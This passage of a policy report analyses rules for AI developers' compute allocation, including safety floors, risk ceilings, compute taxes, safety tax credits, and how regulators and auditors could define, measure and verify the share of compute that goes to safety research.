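| Year-long pause, freed chips go to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% | 33% |
| Year-long pause, all chips go to customers | 63% | 69% | 62% | 66% |
| Safety floor alone | 46% | 68% | 39% | 54% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | 10% | 77% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% | 75% |

The two pauses are equally long, but in the main case one leaves a 20 percent risk and the other 63 percent, mostly because of how the chips are used during each pause. In this model, the simplest pause in the AI Futures Project's proposal, with all compute going to customers, therefore provides little besides extra time.

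Gan's equations support the objection that constant shares gain time too early. When the minimum shares hold capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18, but about 11 of the 12 extra months come before AI models reach the midpoint of Gan's capability scale. Minimum shares still do best in the main case, because early models are not very dangerous. Spending longer with them adds little risk, and what developers learn in that time protects every later model.

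How much this matters depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects. If productivity triples during the takeoff period, the risk ceiling does slightly better than the minimum shares. If half of the early knowledge is lost by the end, the minimum shares still cut the risk by more than half, but the ceiling slightly raises it.

The risk ceiling does badly in the main case because the simulated developer runs at full speed until month 13, when the danger reaches the limit, and then slows just enough to stay there. The limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent together. Over 30 months, that would permit a total risk of up to 77 percent, which is more than the risk at full speed. A monthly ceiling therefore does little to limit total risk unless the regulator also limits how long developers can stay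 near it.

As in the race model, slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. The minimum shares would then raise the risk by 5 percentage points, and the lag would raise it by 17. The lag does more harm because it adds most of its time near the end. It lasts 21 months in Gan's main case, more than twice the AI Futures Project's nine, so these results are not a forecast for the shorter lag.

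### When a risk ceiling and a deadline can both be kept

A regulator might promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and, to protect its country's lead over a rival, that no model will arrive more than a year late. Gan shows that whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

Without any safety research, the last model of the takeoff period would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would follow in about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, and the developer would have to halve it almost six times to get below the ceiling. In the main case, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip used for safety research, so the whole task takes about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12.

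If safety research is only 57 percent as productive as in the main case, the task takes all 30 months. Below that level, no policy can satisfy both promises. Even at 57 percent, the developer would have no chips left to build the model, so the minimum productivity must be somewhat higher.

Gan then describes a policy that works at 69 percent and above. For the first year, the developer uses all its chips for safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as many chips. It can then carry out its original development plan with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and it uses the rest for more safety research. Every model arrives exactly a year later than planned. Gan does not settle whether any policy would work between 57 and 69 percent.

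In the main case, this policy leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling leaves a 65 percent risk, although it obeys the same ceiling and deadline. Because a risk ceiling alone does not make developers prepare, a regulator that adopts one has good reason to add an early safety floor.

However, the policy leaves customers without service for 30 months, which few companies could afford. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the service they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as in the main case, the developer can spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then resume serving customers, which reduces their loss to 4.1 percent. The policy also relies on early research remaining useful. If half of it is lost by the end, safety research has to be slightly more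 productive than the main case assumes.

Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan derives the main-case value from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a risk ceiling could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. If a government today promised both a risk ceiling and a deadline, it would be guessing that it could keep both promises.

### A tax or a ceiling

If safety research turns out weaker than expected, models under fixed shares arrive on the same dates but are more dangerous, while a risk ceiling keeps the monthly danger at the limit but lengthens the delay. In Gan's simulation, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if research is half as productive, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive.

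Gan compares this with the choice between setting a price and setting a quantity, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax on compute fixes the price of using more, and developers decide how much to use. A ceiling fixes the amount, and the cost to developers depends on how much they wanted to use. If the regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, it could get the same result either way. Weitzman's test shows which to choose when the regulator does not know this.

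Suppose a developer buys compute for capability research in units. The first unit is worth either $8 million or $12 million to it, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth $1 million less. Only the developer knows which case applies. Each unit also does $4 million of expected harm to other people. Ideally, the developer would stop when another unit is worth only $4 million, which means buying 4 units in the first case and 8 in the second. A tax of $4 million per unit would lead it to do so in both cases. A ceiling of 6 units would be 2 too high in the first case and 2 too low in the second.

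Now suppose the harm rises steeply, starting at $4 million for the sixth unit and increasing by $3 million with each further unit. The best amounts are now 5.5 and 6.5 units, so a ceiling of 6 is off by only half a unit in either case. The developer still responds to the tax by buying 4 or 8 units, which is off by 1.5.

A tax is therefore better when the value of extra compute to developers falls faster than the harm from it rises. A ceiling is better when the harm rises faster. If *v* is the rate at which the value falls, *h* the rate at which the harm rises, and *σ*² the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about the value, the expected advantage of the tax is

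*σ*² × (*v* − *h*) / (2*v*²).

In the example, *σ*² is 4 and *v* is 1. The tax is better by $2 million when *h* is 0 and worse by $4 million when *h* is 3. Greater uncertainty about the value increases the difference between the two options but does not change which is better.

Nobody has measured these slopes for AI. If catastrophic risk stays low until models reach some dangerous level and then climbs quickly, the test favours a tax well below that level and a ceiling near it. Gan's scenario assumes this pattern, with three quarters of the danger at full speed falling in the last three months.

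Another argument for a ceiling on the most dangerous work is that a research breakthrough may make extra compute both more valuable to the developer and more dangerous to everyone else. Under a tax, the developer would then buy more compute just when it did the most harm, which a ceiling would prevent.

### Taxing all compute

A tax on capability research, like a ceiling on it, requires someone to decide which chips are being used for that research. A government could avoid this by taxing all compute, perhaps when companies buy or rent chips, but safety research would then cost more too.

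Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what happens next. Developers compete for a prize, and each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If a developer uses an amount *X*ₚ for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, its performance *p* and its odds *s* of avoiding a disaster are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*).

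*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises. When compute costs more, identical developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Their models are safer because they are less powerful, but they also get less safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that the price rise increases safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

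Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a tax makes developers halve both kinds of compute. The odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by 41 percent if *θ* is 2, but fall by 16 percent if *θ* is 0.5. So a general compute tax helps only if making models safe gets much harder as they become more powerful. Jensen and colleagues base this on computer solutions at many test points, not on a full proof, and they note that little research exists on how safety improves with compute.

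A government could instead make compute cheaper for a developer that takes safety seriously. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A moderate subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the rivals may cut safety to keep up. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often increases the risk. The government would therefore have to choose one developer and subsidise it enough that its rivals could not compete. The result also assumes that better performance makes the prize easier to win but not larger.

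Existing compute subsidies have other aims. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Beijing's city government gives AI companies 100 million yuan a year in compute subsidies, covering up to 30 percent of their computing costs. The paper evaluates these subsidies by how much they benefit consumers. If *θ* is high, as many people who worry about AI safety believe, cheaper compute for everyone would make disasters more likely.

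### A tax credit for safety work

A tax credit lowers the cost of safety work only. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent credit for research in the United States on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings except for sensitive details, and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The Treasury and the IRS would run the program, which would expire after ten years.

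The proposal does not specify whether the credit applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. If a company raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million, a credit on the whole amount would pay it $25.25 million for $1 million of extra work, while a credit on the increase would pay $250,000. The second version is much better value, although a fast-growing developer would still collect money for increases it had already planned.

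The credit also covers eight broad areas, including data privacy, bias, and how people work with AI. Much of this is ordinary product development for a company that sells AI to businesses, so the company could easily relabel that work to claim the credit. A company that owes no tax would gain nothing at first unless the government paid the credit in cash, which the proposal does not mention.

Even a well-designed credit would do little about the race, because it refunds part of the cost of safety work but does not make up for the lead a company may lose by moving chips away from its next model. A credit is more useful for safety work that needs people and money but few chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave the decision to each company, so the credit could not guarantee any minimum.

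### Waiting for a risk threshold

Any of these limits could apply permanently or only once AI reaches a certain level of danger. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues for waiting. It proposes first working out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. The government would encourage a developer to move chips and staff away from that work only if the developer crossed a threshold. Those chips and staff could be used to serve customers, build new applications, make models safer, or help society withstand attacks that use AI.

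The argument for waiting is that slower research causes harms, such as later medical treatments and lower economic growth, while its benefits are uncertain. The Institute for Progress does not think that the automation of AI research yet justifies moving resources. It also expects that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on a threshold, because someone who thinks AI will never reach it gives up nothing by accepting the rule.

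The think tank wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, with plans for moving researchers and compute and for keeping the companies commercially viable. Its example thresholds are an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, one that helps make a biological weapon cheaply, and a series of incidents in which misbehaving models cause a set amount of harm. These are much easier to recognise than a 1 percent monthly risk, but some would show that a danger had already arrived. Crossing a threshold would also only lead the government to consider moving resources, so developers would not know in advance what they would have to do.

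The AI Futures Project would also save the strictest limits until roughly when AI can fully automate coding. But it warns that AI may have passed more dangerous points by the time everyone agrees it has reached that one. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that waited until the midpoint of the capability scale would have less than three months left at full speed. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends trying out a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent now, so that auditors and developers can work out the details before the government needs a stricter rule.

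## Defining and counting safety work and compute

The AI Futures Project would start its safety floor at about 5 percent of compute. The same developer's safety share can fall below that or reach four times that level, depending on how a regulator counts. To calculate the share, the regulator has to decide which work counts as safety, what total to divide it by, what period to measure, and which compute belongs to the company.

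### One developer, three safety shares

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for developers to publish regular accounts of their compute. It includes this hypothetical example of how a company might divide its compute.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
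| Research and development with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse of the models | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the output | 2% |

Suppose that all research with little effect on capabilities is safety research, although at a real company this category would probably include some product work. Suppose also that a tenth of capability research, or 6.4 percent of all compute, makes models safer as well as stronger. The company's safety share could then be any of the following.

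| Definition | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research, out of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Dedicated safety research, out of research compute | 4 / (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Dedicated safety research, misuse classifiers and mixed research, out of research and classifier compute | (4 + 4 + 6.4) / (64 + 4 + 4) | 20% |

The company does the same work in all three cases. If a rule required 10 percent of all compute to go to dedicated safety research, the company would have to devote another 6 percent of its compute to it. Under the broadest definition, the company could move all the compute for that research to capability research and still meet the requirement, with 14 percent.

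It is hard to decide whether misuse classifiers should count toward a company's safety minimum. They prevent harm, but they run whenever customers use the models, so if they counted, a company with growing sales would meet more of its minimum without doing extra research. Excluding them also has a drawback, because some promising safety measures need a lot of compute while a model is in use. The AI Futures Project gives better monitoring as an example. A regulator could set one minimum for research and another for monitoring.

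The share also depends on how the regulator treats idle chips. Dean and Larsen include spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use in the total. If the regulator leaves these out, the 4 percent share becomes 4.3 percent. If it lets the company count them as a reserve for safety research, the share becomes 11 percent, and the company meets a 10 percent floor without running any extra experiments.

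### The period and the boundary

Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months, and safety research gets 10 percent of it in the first half of the year and 4 percent in the second. The second half has twice as many chip-hours, so the share for the whole year is 6 percent, rather than the simple average of 7. An annual minimum of 6 percent would allow this drop, and would also allow the developer to leave its safety work until December, after the year's models had come out.

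A safety team may need 20,000 chips one month and very few the next, so a minimum applied over a period as short as two weeks would push it to run useless jobs in the quiet weeks. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies report every two weeks. A regulator could ask for reports that often but apply the minimum to an average over several months. The regulator would at least have to state the period clearly, which OpenAI apparently failed to do in its 2023 pledge.

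A compute rule has to define which chips count as a developer's, because developers often use chips that belong to someone else, and other companies run developers' models on their own chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, at the end of 2025. That excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add about 25 percent. Including them would raise the number of chips required by a 10 percent safety floor from 170,000 to about 212,000. OpenAI shares in the revenue from the Microsoft chips but does not control them, so it would have to take the extra 42,000 from its own data centres.

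Google shows the reverse problem. Epoch AI estimates that the company had around 4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used slightly less than half of them. The rest went to outside cloud customers and to uses such as recommending content. A 5 percent floor would require about 200,000 H100 equivalents if it applied to the whole company, which is more than 10 percent of what the lab uses, but less than 100,000 if it applied to the lab alone.

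Counting chips by owner would also credit some of them to the wrong developer. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. A rule on how developers use compute should therefore count those chips as Anthropic's. The AI Futures Project would also let a developer meet its safety floor with compute it donates to outside safety nonprofits.

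### What is known about actual shares

Anthropic has published the only figure for safety work's share of compute that comes from a developer's own compute records. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety work here includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation.

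Anthropic also put the safety share of research that AI systems carried out themselves at 12 percent, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Under a rule that covered only AI-run research, the company's safety share for the same week would therefore have been twice as high. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

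Research appears to take 66 to 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, based on its accounts for the first half of 2026, so 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the total. This conversion is rough because it combines chip use in one week with spending over six months. That week may also have been unusual, especially if a large training run started or finished in it.

The estimate leaves out safety work that needs little compute. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research relies more on people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delaying releases. Gan reports that Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models so that safety measures could keep up. A company that holds back a finished model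 for two months may give up a great deal of revenue without changing its compute share.

The registration statement is more reliable on customers, because the figures come from financial accounts. Compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware puts spending on compute for these customers at $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion a year later, but total compute spending rose much faster, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion.

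These figures are in dollars and cover only paying customers. The remaining 73 percent in 2026 combines research, model development, the company's internal use of Claude, and free users. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use cost at most $640 million. Counting free users as customers could raise the customer share to as much as 34 percent. The AI Futures Project's example of a 70 percent minimum would require Anthropic to at least double the customer share, whether or not free users are counted.

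How free users are counted could even change whether the chips for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares the two sources by how much each lowers the risk for the same loss of service. In the main case, research is the better source whenever it already has more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic's research share is 73 percent, but without free users it could be as low as 66 percent, and without internal use it might fall below 64. Gan concludes from the 2026 accounts that research is the better source, but acknowledges that its true share could be below the threshold.

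The share of compute spending that goes to research also differs between companies and changes quickly. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A safety floor set at 10 percent of research spending would therefore have fallen from about 7.5 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending to about 5 percent in one year.

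When a company publishes no compute records, outsiders have to measure its safety work in other ways, such as by counting publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of publications judged to be about safety fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI.

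Commenters pointed out problems that make these trends hard to trust. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that Finke had not searched. More seriously, developers seldom publish work that makes their best models more capable, so the public record omits most of the total research that safety work is compared with. A company could double its secret capability research without changing the share of its publications that are about safety.

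### Why safety and capability research are hard to separate

The AI Futures Project expects most research at a developer to mix safety and capabilities work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and also makes it a better product. A method that shows why a model made a mistake could help researchers remove a dangerous tendency or raise the model's score on a coding test. The developer might not know which when it starts the experiment, and a regulator knows less than the developer.

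Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of models to help with these. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases remain unclear.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out what a good definition has to achieve. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress considerably, even if companies rename or rearrange their projects to avoid the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on which projects it covers. A regulator could meet these conditions by counting everything an AI company does as capability work. But companies would then have no reason to move chips to safety research,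 and the public would have less access to the models.

Westover and Sheffield exempt some work but count doubtful cases as capability work, because they think wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than wrongly exempting one that speeds up AI. They also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if auditors found the definition too hard to apply.

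This approach makes cheating harder, but it could distort safety research. Under a tight ceiling on capability work, using chips to make models follow instructions would leave fewer for training. A developer would then prefer safety projects with no commercial use, which may not reduce risk the most.

However, too generous a definition of safety work could defeat a limit on capability research. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of its minimums of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leave at most 5 percent for capability research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. So even if only a fifth of the safety compute has this side effect, capability research gets twice as much effective compute as the limit is meant to allow.

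Gan estimates how much knowing about such side effects would help a regulator. In the model, the regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, and Gan tests 13 possibilities. In ten of them, safety research does not advance capabilities, and the risk of catastrophe under the fixed shares is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best shares an informed regulator could choose from the same set. In the other three, safety research does advance capabilities, and the gap reaches 5.9 points. An informed regulator would know that stronger models would arrive sooner than the shares alone suggested, and could require more safety research.

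Knowing in advance whether the side effect existed would remove that 5.9-point gap, but knowing whether safety research was productive would not reduce it. The figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that a regulator should put some effort into measuring how much safety research speeds up capability research.

### Counting only published work

The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the work they do with their safety compute, so auditors would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment. If a company used this compute for capability research, it would pay for the compute and its competitors would get the results for free.

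The deterrent may be weaker than it sounds. A company under a safety floor has to use those chips for published work anyway, so leaving out capability experiments doesn't free the chips for private use. Only the prospect of helping rivals deters it. Suppose an improvement is worth $50 million to the company if it stays secret and $10 million once everyone has it. The company would rather run the experiment on its private chips. But if a ceiling on capability research has left none to spare, it can still gain $10 million by running the experiment on the chips set aside for published work, probably more than it would earn from a safety result.

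Requiring publication could also make safety research less informative. The strictest version would require a company to publish all the code used in the research and every intermediate and final result. The company would then avoid using its real training code and newest algorithms in safety experiments, because competitors would see them. Its researchers might study an outdated or simplified system instead and learn little about the models the company sells.

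The AI Futures Project therefore proposes a compromise. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code except types approved for secrecy in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still published. The government would raise the floor from 5 to perhaps 25 percent only once the arrangement was producing useful safety research without too much progress on capabilities.

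The auditors would probably get many requests. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That assessment was about capability research, where a company has the most to hide, but safety experiments on the newest models would reveal some of the same details. Auditors who refused every request would push researchers back to simplified systems.

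Some results would also be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help make a weapon. Foreign developers can read whatever American ones publish. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because there would be less for them to copy. Forcing American companies to publish every advance that came out of their safety compute would weaken that effect.

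Publication also does not prove that the work was good. A company could fill its quota with large, pointless experiments and publish them all. Outside researchers could at least notice this, which they cannot do when the work is secret.

As an alternative, the AI Futures Project would let the research stay private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its own models. The government would then adjust the floor based on those gains. This would keep experiments close to the real systems, but auditors would again have to make the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

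### How little relabelling a company needs

A company can meet a floor without changing its work by relabelling a small part of its research. In Dean and Larsen's example, safety research takes 4 of the 68 points of compute used for all research. To reach 10 percent, the company needs 6.8 points, and it can get the missing 2.8 by relabelling about one in 23 of the chips now doing capability research. An auditor who classified 95 percent of capability research correctly could miss all of the relabelling.

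Relabelling does the most harm when a floor also leads careful companies to cut their safety work. Suppose one developer gives 15 percent of its research compute to safety, another of the same size gives 4 percent, and the government sets a floor of 10 percent. The first developer can cut its share to 10 percent and still advertise that it meets the standard. If the second reaches 10 percent by relabelling other work as safety, both report full compliance, but the compute they actually give to safety has fallen by more than a quarter.

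This cannot happen in Gan's simulations, which assume that the safety share never falls below its starting point. A real rule could do the same by requiring any developer whose previous share was above the floor to maintain that share. But a company that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep its share low until the rule took effect.

Dean and Larsen doubt that their basic accounting method could withstand companies trying hard to get around it. They argue that with additional checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it would be good enough for a rule that cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent, as in one of their examples. But it would be much too large for a safety floor, because auditors could entirely miss the 6-point shortfall of a company that devoted 4 percent of its compute to safety when 10 percent was required.

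### What chip counts can establish

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute without access to its offices. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the power needs of Nvidia's chips to convert this into 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch then checked the result against reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If OpenAI averaged about a million H100 equivalents over the year, it used 8.8 billion H100-hours at roughly $1.80 each.

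Such estimates are much less certain for Google and Meta, which own most of their chips and use them for many purposes besides frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the compute a developer uses and the compute it owns.

A regulator also has to add up different kinds of chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Suppose a company has 90 new chips and 10 old ones that are a third as fast, and gives the old ones to its safety team. Safety research then gets 10 percent of the chip-hours but only 3.6 percent of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would require companies to convert all their chips to a common unit and publish the ratios. But Epoch AI warns that peak speed is only a rough guide to how a chip performs in practice.

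Chip counts are useful for checking that a company has not left anything out. If its suppliers delivered 10 billion chip-hours and its accounts cover only 9 billion, the company needs to explain the other 1 billion. But chip counts don't measure how the company used the chips.

### What cloud companies can see

A cloud company can tell training a model from running one, which helps enforce a limit on large training runs. This helps much less with enforcing a minimum amount of compute for serving customers, because a lot of capability research also consists of running finished models. Developers use them as coding agents, to generate training data, and to produce the practice attempts that later models learn from. From the outside, much of this can look like serving customers.

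Each cloud company also sees only the part of a developer's work that runs on its own machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has compute deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, among others. If Anthropic did its safety research with one supplier and its training with another, neither supplier could work out what share of Anthropic's total compute went to safety. A regulator would have to combine all the suppliers' records and would still need Anthropic to say who had used each model and why.

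### What auditors inside the company can check

Dean and Larsen want each developer to keep a log of all its compute. Each entry would record how many chip-hours a job took, when it ran, who started it and what kind of chip it used. Entries for research jobs would also have the code and data attached. When the developer ran a model, the log would show which model it was and whether the output later went into training. Serving a customer would count as capability work if the developer trained on the output. The AI Futures Project would instead ban that kind of training.

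The log would also have to connect each job to the AI agent that started it. Soni reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. No team of auditors could read all of their work, so Dean and Larsen would have AI systems and people share the work of classifying jobs.

To let the public check the results, each report would describe around 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. Suppose that 10 percent of the compute in this group really went to capability research. The chance that at least one such project turns up in the sample is

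1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45 percent, but taking a fresh sample every two weeks raises it to about 97 percent after six reports.

The chance is 96 percent only if readers recognise every mislabelled project they see. If they recognise only one in ten, it drops to 26 percent. A larger sample reduces the risk of drawing no mislabelled projects, but it helps less if the company has become good at describing capability research as safety research.

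Auditors also cannot check jobs that never enter the log. For example, a developer could pay another firm to run experiments on that firm's chips. The log would also omit conversations that customers do not allow the company to store, so an auditor could see how much compute those customers used but not what for. Dean and Larsen also worry about executives who lie and staff who hide work from them. They propose that companies state explicitly that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying research, and publish those statements somewhere that false reporting carries a penalty.

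Even honest records can be hard for auditors to interpret. METR had extensive access at Anthropic while studying the speed of research there, rather than how the company divides its chips. It found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Auditors may often face the same uncertainty when deciding whether an experiment is mainly about safety.

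## Setting the number

Proposed safety floors range from 5 percent to a third. Nobody has measured how much safety work would be enough, so each number depends on a judgment about something else, such as what balance between safety and capabilities is fair or how much service customers can give up.

### One third, and 5 percent rising to 25

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper, which has 25 authors, in May 2024. Its only argument for the size of the share is that safety funding would then be comparable to capabilities funding. A one-third share would equal capabilities funding only if capabilities also received a third and the rest went to something else.

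Bengio and colleagues also cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. Those estimates support spending more, but not any particular amount. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much safer AI would be if a third were spent on safety instead of a quarter, and they say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

The proposed third of the budget would cover a wide range of work, including reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and building defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Some of this work needs people more than chips, so spending a third of the budget on it might use much less than a third of the compute. If a third of research compute had to go to safety as well, the developer with the 50/5/45 split would have to raise its safety share from 5 to about 18 percent of all its chips.

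The AI Futures Project proposes setting the safety share at 5 percent of all compute at first and later raising it to perhaps 25 percent. Both figures are examples from a set of proposals that the group wrote in about a week. The starting share is low to guard against misuse of the safety compute, so it reflects how far a government can trust its auditors more than how much safety research the world needs. The group modelled how much the 25 percent floor, together with its 70 percent customer share, would slow capability research, but not how much the extra safety research would achieve.

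### What a whole country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how much a society should pay to make it less likely that AI kills everyone. Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per person (about $85,000).

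How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and a single catastrophe may happen at the end of a decade. They should spend more on safety until another dollar there is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. That happens when

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety and *δ* is the probability of catastrophe. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, *V* is about 180. If *δ* is 1 percent and *η* is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income on safety.

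In the full model, *η* and *δ* change as spending rises. Jones's main case assumes that the risk is 1 percent if society spends nothing and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. It also assumes that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. If people place no value on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If they also cared about a future population as large as today's, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 percent.

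Because the true values are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The average result was 8.1 percent of national income, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero. Whether any spending is worthwhile depends on the product of three quantities: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of income. In the main case this is

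0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1. If money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

These percentages also cannot be used as a developer's safety share, because they apply to a whole country's income. One percent of US national income is roughly $290 billion a year, while Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. A floor on a few developers could not raise anything close to the sum Jones has in mind, so his estimate is a better argument for public spending than for a floor. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. He also assumes that AI arrives on schedule, so his model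 cannot be used to compare spending more on safety with slowing down.

### How much safety customers can pay for

A regulator setting a floor for developers has to compare safety work with other uses of the same chips. Gan's allocation model compares them for one developer, using the same 50/5/45 split, 18-month takeoff period and 75 percent risk as the race model. The regulator tries to minimize that risk within two limits: no model may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period.

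Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. If *s* is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the speed of learning, compared with the speed at 5 percent, is

*y*(*s*) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(*s*/5).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer also learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows only with the square root of dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent raises learning by only about a fifth (*y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.414 = 1.207).

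If the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share of the compute falls from 45 percent to *i* percent. Gan assumes that the value of their service rises with the square root of their compute, so they lose a fraction 1 − √(*i*/45) of that value. If they lose 11.5 percent of the value, they keep 35.2 percent of the compute, and the safety share rises to 14.77 percent.

Learning is then 36 percent faster. At the original speed, a month of learning multiplies all later danger by *e*^(−0.086). By month 16, the additional learning comes to about

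16 × 0.086 × 0.36 ≈ 0.5,

which makes the danger at that point about 39 percent lower than it would have been. Since most of the danger comes in the last three months, the total hazard falls by nearly as much, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The 14.77 percent is therefore the most that customers can fund within a limit Gan chose, not an estimate of how much safety research is enough. A regulator willing to ask more of customers would set a much higher number, as the table shows. In every row, capability research keeps 50 percent of compute and no model is late.

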